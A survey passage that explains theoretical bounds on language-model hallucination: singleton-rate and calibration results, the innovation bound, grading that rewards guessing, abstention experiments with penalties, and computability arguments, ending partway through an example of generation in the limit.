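Kalai and colleagues found a more general proof, which covers errors of every kind. It compares generating text with the yes/no task of deciding whether a text is valid. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. In the yes/no task, half of the texts come from the source, which produces only valid ones, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

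Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if its probability of generating that text is above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that the source gives to them.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a model can make in the test. One is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model accepts an error only if it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that share. The model's total probability of generating the errors it accepts is therefore at least twice their combined share of the test.

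The model may also reject a valid text. Let q be the total probability that the source produces a rejected valid text. These texts make up q/2 of the test. The source never produces errors, so q is also its total probability for all rejected texts. The model's total probability for the rejected texts must be within δ of q. At most |V| of them are valid, and the model gives each of those a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E|. The model must therefore give the rejected errors a total probability of at least q − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

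Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people are missing from the data, and a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 possible statements. Of these, 364,000 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000, which is below the threshold, so it rejects them all and misclassifies the valid half of the test. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%. The factor of 2 can't be much larger, because a model that has no information about the birthdays still gets half of the yes/no test right.

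In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one word at a time makes no statistical difference, since any distribution over whole texts is equivalent to a set of next-word probabilities. Their proof does not depend on the order in which a model produces its words. They are responding to an explanation people sometimes give for hallucination, which is that a model writing word by word can begin a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have no good way to finish it.

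### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict a large body of text. It usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log g(x) over texts x from the source. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can lower this loss whenever δ isn't zero.

Suppose that the source gives a total probability of 80% to the texts that the model accepts, but the model gives them 90%. Multiply the model's probability for every accepted text by a number s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss changes by

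ln(1 + 0.9(s − 1)) − 0.8 ln s.

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so making s slightly smaller reduces the loss. In general, the size of the slope is δ. If the network can adjust s this way, and training has reached a point where no small adjustment reduces the loss, δ must be near zero.

The loss in this argument must be measured on new text from the source. A model that only reproduces its training texts has a low loss on them, but a very high loss on a new text to which it assigns almost no probability, and its δ is large.

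A small δ is a much weaker condition than full generative calibration, because it compares the totals for only one set of texts. The even guesses in the example with 1,000 people satisfied it exactly. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often samples of real and generated text are above the threshold. As evidence that pretrained models are calibrated, they cite OpenAI's finding that, before further training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options matched how often those options were right. That is a related form of calibration, but it doesn't measure δ for open-ended text.

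### Questions, abstentions and arbitrary answers

The same proof works when a model answers prompts. The ratio |V|/|E| then becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. Kalai and colleagues apply this version to arbitrary facts. For each question, they draw the correct answer uniformly at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the other questions. The source sometimes gives the correct answer and sometimes abstains, and how often it abstains can vary by question. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it rather than abstaining.

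With N training examples, any learning algorithm produces a model that satisfies

error rate ≥ (singleton rate) − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with at least 99% probability, where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat the answers to unseen questions as if they were drawn after training, which they can do because the training data contain no information about those answers. Suppose the trained model, used as a yes/no classifier, accepts 100 of the 365 dates for an unseen birthday. The true date then has a 265/365 chance of being rejected, and a random wrong date has a 100/365 chance of being accepted. These two error rates average exactly one half, and they would still do so if the model accepted 10 dates or 300.

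On unseen questions, the model therefore does no better than a coin toss. Here the missing mass is the probability that the next example answers a question that no training example has answered. Unseen questions add about half of this mass to the misclassification rate, and multiplying by the factor of 2 gives the whole missing mass. The singleton rate again estimates the missing mass, and the term with √N accounts for the error in that estimate and for random variation in sampling.

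A calibrated model can come close to this minimum. It copies the source on every question that the training data answer. On the others it abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise guesses evenly. With at least 99% probability, its error rate is at most

(singleton rate) × (1 − 1/(M + 1)) + 13/√N,

where M is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%

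For birthdays, m and M are both 364, so the term 2/m is about 0.5 percentage points. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, the two formulas give these limits:

| Training examples | Sampling correction in the lower bound | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% − δ | 21.2% |
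| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% − δ | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% − δ | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise their result as saying that pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts in this case. That is a good approximation for very large training sets. With a million examples, the proven minimum is below 10%, and with fewer than about 330,000 there is no proven minimum. Adding more data of the same kind would normally lower the singleton rate, so the rows describe different collections with the same rate.

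The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often each comes up in the source. A model may be right about Einstein's birthday every time and still have an error rate of 20%, because its guesses about people absent from its training data are nearly always wrong. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people would see a much higher rate. Kalai and colleagues also expect more errors when the prompts differ from the training data, or when there are several ways to state each fact.

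The problem remains even if the training text includes abstentions such as "I don't know." People who write down a birthday usually know it. A calibrated model generates dates as often as these writers do, including for people whose birthdays were not in its training data. It abstains only as often as the training text does, which may be far less often than the gaps in its data would justify. A developer can correct this after pretraining, but δ may then no longer be small.

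### Country capitals and false citations

Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate for capitals is about zero, and the lower bound on the hallucination rate is zero or negative. This doesn't prove that models will get capitals right, but it removes the statistical reason for errors, and models rarely make them.

By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect models to invent references to books and articles. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so a typical article appears in a journal, on its author's website and in several indexes. Apart from very recent publications, few references should be singletons. Yet false references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal cases that a language model had invented.

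The singleton bound can't explain these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else it learns. If so, a developer could fix the problem by letting the model look up references in a database built from the training data, which contain the necessary information. That database wouldn't help with a birthday that the data never mention.

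### Errors from a poor model

The yes/no theorem also covers families of models that cannot separate valid texts from errors, whatever values training gives to the weights. If even the best member of such a family misclassifies a share of the test examples, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of twice that share, minus the usual corrections.

A trigram model cannot distinguish the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the last two words, "out of". If the prompts are equally common and the possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will choose the wrong pronoun at least half the time. More training data won't help, but a model that can use the first word of the sentence can easily choose the right pronoun.

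For questions like these, with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound without δ. If every question has at least C possible responses, then

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × (lowest misclassification rate in the family).

The trigram models have C = 2 and a lowest misclassification rate of one half, which gives the error rate of one half. A model that has to answer and can't recognise the right answer will make mistakes whether or not it is calibrated.

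Counting letters is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer, 1, follows from a rule, so missing facts can't explain the errors. But the model receives the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was a poorer model for this task.

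Models also hallucinate for reasons other than missing facts. Some requests, such as decrypting a message without the key, require more computation than any model can perform. Unusual prompts can mislead a model that has learned from ordinary ones. Real training data also contain falsehoods, which a model may repeat, whereas the theorems assume that every training text is valid. A measured hallucination rate counts errors from every cause together, so we can't tell how much of a rate above the singleton rate comes from missing facts.

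## Whether deployed language models escape the bound

The bounds on fabrication apply to a model straight after pretraining, but companies rarely release a model in that state. They first put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, give responses that people prefer and make fewer false statements. They may also connect it to a search engine or other tools. Each of these steps can violate an assumption of the theorems, so a released model could hallucinate much less often than its singleton rate suggests.

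### What post-training does to calibration

In OpenAI's summary of their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues list "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and reply that "language models can abstain when uncertain". This is consistent with their theorem, because the theorem subtracts δ from the minimum error rate, and δ is large when a model abstains more often than its training text does.

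Suppose that 20% of the birthday mentions in a very large training set are singletons, and that its writers almost never admit to not knowing a date. After pretraining, the model gives a date for nearly everyone, and at least about 19% of its answers are wrong. Post-training could leave the memorised dates alone and make the model answer "I don't know" about everyone else, which would reduce its error rate to zero. δ would rise to about 20%, because the source assigns about 20% of its probability to dates missing from the training data and the model would now assign them none. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer guarantee any errors.

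To behave this way, the model must be able to tell memorised dates from guesses. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which a model's internal activity, its token probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions revealed its hallucinations. They see no conflict between these findings and their theorem, because even an ideal model would hallucinate if its only goal were to predict text, however much information it had about which statements were guesses.

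The best-known evidence that post-training reduces calibration comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Kalai and Vempala reprint two of OpenAI's graphs, which show that the model was closely calibrated on multiple-choice options before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The same training reduced hallucination. This fits the theory, but the graphs don't measure generative calibration. Reinforcement learning also changed many other things about the model, so the graphs don't show that it hallucinated less because it was less calibrated.

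Post-training doesn't always reduce hallucination. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new facts at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

### Why giving up calibration is not enough

The theorems subtract miscalibration from the bound, but Das and Srivastava show that bad calibration does not by itself let a model escape it. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. Under the assumptions of Kalai and Vempala, nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated.

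The proof needs only two of those assumptions. The first is that there are at most K true statements, which is far fewer than the number of unseen statements, |U|. The second is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Then, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ (innovation rate) × (1 − 100K/|U|).

Suppose K is a million and |U| is a trillion. At most a million of the trillion unseen statements are true, and each is equally likely to be true, so each has at most a one-in-a-million chance. However the model spreads its probability over unseen statements, on average no more than a millionth of it goes to true ones. A nonnegative quantity reaches 100 times its average at most 1% of the time, so with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's innovation is false.

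The hallucination rate also can't exceed the innovation rate, since only unseen statements can be false. Under these assumptions, the two rates are nearly equal.

An extreme case shows the difference from the earlier bound. A model could spread all its probability evenly over unseen statements. If the missing mass is 20%, the model's miscalibration is 80%, and Kalai and Vempala's formula gives a minimum hallucination rate of −60%, which guarantees nothing. But the model's innovation rate is 100%, so nearly everything it generates is false. Miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it moves probability towards facts in the training data or towards abstention.

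Das and Srivastava also show that more training data would not by itself end hallucination. With only these two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound includes an error term that grows with the number of training examples, so in the example above it guarantees nothing once there are a million of them. The innovation bound has no such term. More data can still help by turning unseen facts into seen ones, but it doesn't make the model's remaining innovations any more likely to be true.

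Their experiments support the link between innovation and hallucination only for very simple models. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. The innovation rate was the share of generated texts that did not appear among the training reviews. To measure hallucination, they labelled about 900 texts by hand as possible reviews or not, and asked four language models to make the same judgment. The two rates were close for every n-gram model and every judge.

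This meaning of "hallucination" is unusual, since a readable review can still describe a meal that nobody ate. The n-gram models also produced much garbled text, which made new output easy to recognise as bad. A current language model can write a new review that nobody would reject, so by this measure it could innovate constantly and almost never hallucinate. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern models.

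### A model that only repeats or abstains

By the innovation theorem, a model can avoid hallucination completely only by never producing an unseen statement. For example, a model that answers a question if its training data contain the answer and otherwise abstains has an innovation rate of zero, so its hallucination rate is also zero.

Whether abstaining counts as innovation depends on how the theory defines a statement. Das and Srivastava treat every string of words as a statement, which is true if the source could produce it. If nobody in the source ever writes "I don't know", a model that does so hallucinates by definition. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by letting a document state no fact at all and counting the empty fact as true. They also separate a fact from its wording, so a model in their theory could rephrase what it had learned without innovating.

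Such a model would be good for looking up birthdays, but it couldn't do most of what people want from a language model. It could add two numbers only if someone had already written down the sum. It couldn't summarise a new report, and it could write only programs that were already in its training data.

These tasks differ from recalling birthdays because their answers follow from information the model already has. A model that could tell systematic facts from arbitrary ones could give new answers to sums, but only repeat birthdays from its training data or abstain. Kalai and Vempala think language models could conceivably learn to make this distinction.

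### Shifting probability towards repeated facts

A developer can also lower the innovation rate without teaching the model to abstain. Miao and Kearns probably did this by repeating some training examples in their experiments with invented biographies, which also measured the downside. Their training samples had singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They tracked the hallucination rate, which is the share of false statements when the model wrote freely, and the inaccuracy rate, which is the share of wrong completions when the model was prompted for one particular fact.

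In the test where late repetition cut hallucination by about 40%, the singleton rate was 27.65%. Inaccuracy stayed near its level before the repetition began. In a comparison run without repetition, inaccuracy kept falling slowly while hallucination remained high. Repetition therefore reduced hallucination in free writing but prevented some further learning.

Across the settings that Miao and Kearns tried, the best reduction was 38% with 1.5 times the original training computation and 62% with 2.5 times. Repeating examples both early and late gave no benefit, even in models where repeating them only early or only late had worked.

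As a side effect, the model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. Developers normally remove duplicates from training data to prevent memorisation and help a model handle new cases, and Miao and Kearns don't know whether repetition would damage skills such as arithmetic. Their models also had no option to abstain, although "I don't know" is more useful than a true statement about somebody else when a model is asked for a fact it has never seen.

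### Inference, lookup and tools

The innovation theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails when the truth of some unseen statements can be inferred from the training data. If the data include the facts that Ana was born in 1950 and Ben in 1952, then "Ana is older than Ben" must be true and "Ben is older than Ana" must be false, even if neither statement appears in the data.

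Like Kalai and Vempala, Das and Srivastava prove a relaxed version of their bound, which allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average and multiplies the correction term by r. In the example with a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, r = 100 lowers the guaranteed false share of innovation from 99.99% to 99%. But if the model can be certain of even one unseen statement, r must be at least a million, and the guarantee disappears.

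The bound can still apply to arbitrary facts alone, such as what someone ate for lunch, because the assumption can be approximately right for them. The theorem then limits how reliably a model can generate claims about such facts, but it has no bearing on the model's arithmetic or programs.

Letting a model look facts up can lower its minimum error rate. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the model and its search system as one system whose training data include everything it can search. Suppose 20% of users' birthday questions concern people missing from the training data, and an online register covers nine tenths of those people. If the model always finds and copies the right entry, it lacks the answer to only 2% of the questions. A model that always answers will get nearly all of those wrong, so its minimum error rate falls from about 20% to about 2%.

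A search also gives the model a text that someone can check its answer against. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a developer could compare the answer with the document and filter out mistakes. They note that OpenAI reported reducing this kind of hallucination in GPT-4 more than hallucinations about the world at large. Models still misread their sources, but those errors don't follow from the singleton bound.

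Other tools supply information that no training set contains. A calculator gives the answer to a new sum, and running a program shows whether it crashes. Das and Srivastava interpret their result to mean that hallucination follows from innovation without feedback. If developers can check new outputs and correct the model, hallucination may fall even though the model keeps innovating.

Search can't answer everything, however. Kalai and colleagues write in the OpenAI summary that some models get close to 100% on SimpleQA, a standard test of short factual questions, and so hardly hallucinate on it. They don't explain how, but the models probably use web search. They add that accuracy in real use will stay below 100%, because some information is unavailable and some questions are ambiguous. If a birthday appears in no public record, even a model with perfect search has to guess or abstain, just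 like a model without search.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Abstaining takes less ability than answering. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that has learned no Māori. It can reply "I don't know" to every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out how reliable each answer is. Many models still guess, and they attribute much of this to the tests that developers use.

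Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever information the model has. The list of plausible answers is finite and at least one of them is correct, so some answer has a positive chance of being correct and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, and still outrank a model that always abstains.

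Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests from four leaderboards, covering science, mathematics, programming and general conversation. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

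One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that always answers wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

Developers use test scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading favours models that guess. Their proof shows which behaviour scores highest, but not how much the scores influence developers. OpenAI has released at least one model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, that was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini because it abstained more often. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, almost three times as many errors.

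### Telling the model what a mistake costs

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A model should therefore always guess when L = 0, but answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when L = 1, 75% when L = 3 and 90% when L = 9.

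Exams for people have long used such penalties. The proposal is new mainly in showing the model the penalty, an approach Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. A single model can then guess in one setting and decline to answer in another, and testers can check whether it adjusts.

They tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. This works well for guesses about arbitrary facts, since two random guesses at a birthday agree on average only once in 365 tries, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

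The published scores imply the following results under ordinary conditions, with no mention of a penalty. Rounding could make the last two figures in each group wrong by about a point.

| Model | Right / wrong / abstained | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
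| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check reduced wrong answers by between a third and two thirds for all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.46 to 0.55, GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30, Grok 4 from 0.22 to 0.26 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.17. When the question told the model to make its best guess, Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which also raised every score slightly. A developer using stated penalties would therefore have reason to adopt the method at every penalty tested.

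Stating the penalty also helped without the check. When the penalty was 1 but the question didn't mention it, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When the question stated the penalty, they scored 0.18 and 0.22. The models were somewhat able to hold back uncertain answers, but didn't do so by default.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that the model got fewer than 75% of the questions it answered right, although under the instructions answering was worthwhile only above 75%.

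These error rates come from models from 2025 answering one set of short questions at each provider's default settings. Kalai and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to compare the four models. The error rates also can't be used to test the singleton bound, because that requires the singleton rate of the facts in question, which is calculated from training data that developers of commercial models rarely publish.

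### What abstention costs in right answers

The consistency check removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro. It removed 7 right and 30 wrong for GPT-5, 13 and 32 for Grok 4, and 3 and 10 for Claude Opus 4.5. This tradeoff is worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and for GPT-5 if it does more than about a quarter as much. The check also takes three model calls per question instead of one.

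Post-training can make abstention cheaper than this. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on the same questions, first with no special instructions and then with an instruction to guess:

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100, getting 6 right and 56 wrong. Abstaining had therefore avoided more than nine wrong answers for each right answer it gave up. Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right, slightly less than GPT-5-mini. Without the instruction, o4-mini led by 20.6% to 16.0%, so its apparent advantage came from guessing more.

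Claude Opus 4.5 lost more correct answers by abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess, and it had abstained on about 33% of the questions without that instruction. More than a quarter of those abstentions therefore replaced an answer that would have been right. Some users would want those answers, perhaps with a warning.

The right balance depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that expanding an acronym incorrectly does less harm than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. Users seldom state a penalty for a wrong answer, so a model usually has to infer the stakes from context. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated penalties are closer to ordinary use in this respect.

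Their scoring also leaves out answers between a guess and a refusal. When a model could only guess at someone's exact birthday, "sometime in autumn" may still be a true and useful answer. A model that can give less specific answers loses less by being careful than one that must either name a date or say nothing.

### Questions with no answer in the text

Abstention does the most harm when a model refuses questions it could have answered. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters for both this mistake and the opposite one, answering when the model should abstain. They took 1,000 questions from each of three test sets. The first contains questions with no definite answer, such as those about the future. The second asks about a passage that may not contain the answer, and the third requires several documents,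 one of which may be missing.

Just before a model produced its first token, the researchers compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. On average across the models, the answer token scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The rate ranged from 11% for the best model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, to 41% for the worst, Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

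The models had more information than these decisions suggest. Given a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, they leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a subset of each network's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, while others in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to change the outcome.

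They then trained a small classifier to decide from the activity of these components whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did, and it cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The gains carried over to test sets the classifier had not trained on, and similar gains appeared in models with 27 billion to 35 billion parameters. At least for these models, better use of information already inside the network recovered some of the right answers lost to abstention.

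## Whether computability makes hallucination inevitable

The statistical bounds apply to calibrated models, and a developer can weaken them by teaching a model to abstain or letting it look facts up. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that there is a limit no change of architecture, training data or prompt can remove. Their argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate, and does not depend on how often facts appear in the training data.

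### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that takes any string of text, always stops, and returns another string. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a truth function. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

The proof builds a truth function that defeats every model on a list:

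1. List the models as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training.
2. List all possible questions as question 0, question 1, question 2 and so on.
3. Choose a correct answer to question 0 that differs from model 0's answer, a correct answer to question 1 that differs from model 1's, and continue in this way forever.

Suppose the answers are numbers, and the truth function adds 1 to each answer on the diagonal of the table:

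| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Model 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1 and model 2 on question 2. The truth function is computable, because a program can find the correct answer to question 50 by running model 50 on it and changing the result.

To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later question, so it can be right on at most 50 questions. The constructed world is very unlike ours, because they choose its correct answers to contradict the models on the list. Even a flawless calculator program on the list would get nearly everything wrong.

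The argument requires that a program can list all the models it covers. This is possible for models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which according to Xu and colleagues include all existing language models. But no program can list all the programs that always stop. If one could, the truth function would itself be a program on the list and would have to differ from itself. For computable models in general, Xu and colleagues therefore construct a separate truth function for each model. Suzuki and colleagues prove a version in which every computable model errs on the same truth function. No program can compute that function, since any program that did would be a model that is always right.

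### From the constructed world to real questions

Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real world. But the proof chooses a truth function to contradict the models, like the list of birthdays chosen to contradict a model's guesses, and that function need not match the actual world.

Any model that has to answer will get some real questions wrong. Whether a given computer program will ever stop is a matter of fact, and Turing's theorem implies that any model that always answers yes or no is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could correct those answers with a lookup table and so solve the halting problem, which the theorem rules out.

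Xu and colleagues also list problems that take too long for existing models. One is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are over a trillion strings, so a model will stop early or make a mistake. Another is deciding whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no model with a polynomial running time can always get this right.

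The definition here counts any output that differs from the single correct string as a hallucination. This includes an unfinished list, even though that isn't a plausible falsehood, as well as slips in arithmetic and true answers in different words. Suzuki and colleagues avoid the problem with wording by giving each question a set of acceptable answers.

The theorem also can't explain why models invent birthdays, since recalling a date takes almost no computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for errors on problems that a model has enough computational power to solve. It also doesn't cover models that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, such as from a database.

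Even so, they conclude that language models without external aids or human control cannot make any safety-critical decision automatically. This doesn't follow from the theorem. A model that fails on some questions could still be flawless on one narrow task, such as checking whether a dose is above a fixed limit. Whether a particular model is safe for that task depends on its error rate there, which the diagonal argument doesn't address.

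### Infinitely many errors with a tiny total probability

To show that infinitely many errors can still be rare, Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the truth is and however often users ask each question. The proof has three conditions:

- the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions;
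- every training answer is acceptable, although they note that it would be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were;
- there are enough training examples.

To know in advance how many examples are enough, a developer also needs a limit on how often long questions occur.

In the proof, the model learns by rote memorisation, storing every training question with its answer and returning a blank for any other question. With enough data, it has seen nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Suppose questions are written with an alphabet of 27 characters (the letters and a space) and more than 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. To be 99% confident of a hallucination rate below 1%, the paper's formula requires about 10³⁴ training examples.

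No training method can avoid this exponential growth without some assumption about language. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for every training method given too few examples, there is some truth and some distribution of questions for which its expected hallucination rate is at least 50%. They think real models need less data than this, because real language has patterns a model can learn.

Their result doesn't contradict the statistical bounds on calibrated models. Those bounds depend on facts missing from the training data, and with 10³⁴ examples of short questions, hardly any would be missing. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that any practical problem with hallucination must come from the data or the algorithm rather than the diagonal argument. That is right for average error rates, but a shortage of data can also be permanent, as it is for a birthday that nobody recorded.

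### How much a system can answer without being wrong

The halting problem makes errors unavoidable only for a model that must answer every question. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies systems that can answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". A system that always abstains is never wrong, so Imamura asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong.

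One example uses a formal theory of arithmetic, a set of axioms for proving statements about whole numbers. Some statements are provable, some are refutable (their negation is provable), and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some are neither. No program that always stops can output "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one, even if any output is allowed for the rest.

The proof relies on a classical result that the provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable, which means that no program that always stops can sort all sentences into two piles with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other. A system with complete coverage would do this, with its "yes" answers in one pile and its "no" answers and abstentions in the other.

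Every provable or refutable sentence has a finite proof that settles it, so a program could try all possible proofs in order until it found one for the sentence or its negation. If the theory is consistent, the program would never label a provable sentence refutable or the reverse, but it would run forever on a sentence that is neither. If it instead abstains after a million attempts, it always stops, but it misses sentences whose proofs all come later in the search. A much higher limit will always add some answers, but no limit will cover every provable or refutable sentence.

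The theorem therefore rules out complete coverage but does not set a maximum percentage. Imamura presents it as a direct consequence of known results and makes no claim about hallucination rates.

The theorem does not apply to some areas of mathematics. Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, is decidable, so a program can determine whether any sentence in it is true. Xu and colleagues still list it as a problem on which models are prone to hallucinate, because the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence. A model with limited time could decide the short sentences and abstain on the long ones.

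### Generating from correct examples alone

In these results, someone else chooses the questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) show in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a model has an easier task when it chooses what to state. In their setting, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements in some possible world. An adversary picks the true language from a possibly infinite list of candidates that the algorithm knows. The adversary then shows the strings of the true language one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each example, the algorithm has to produce a new string, and it is never told whether that string is valid.

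Mark Gold introduced a similar game in 1967 in which the algorithm has to identify the true language. He showed that this is impossible for many simple lists, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every list. From some step on, all of their algorithm's outputs are new and valid, even though it may never identify the true language.

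A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this works. Let whole numbers stand for statements, and let the candidates be:

- L₁: all whole numbers, positive and negative;
- L₂: 0 and up;
- L₃: −1 and up;
- L₄: −2 and up;
- and so on, with each language starting one number lower.

Suppose the truth is L₄, and the algorithm always uses the first candidate that fits all the examples so far. L₁ contains every number, so no example will ever rule it out. The algorithm would use L₁ forever and could keep producing false statements such as −7.

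Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead look for critical languages. A candidate is critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits them. At step t, the algorithm examines the first t candidates and generates from the last critical one:

| Step | New example | Candidates that fit, among the first t | Generates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | L₁ | L₁ |
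| 2 | 0 | L₁, L₂ | L₂ |
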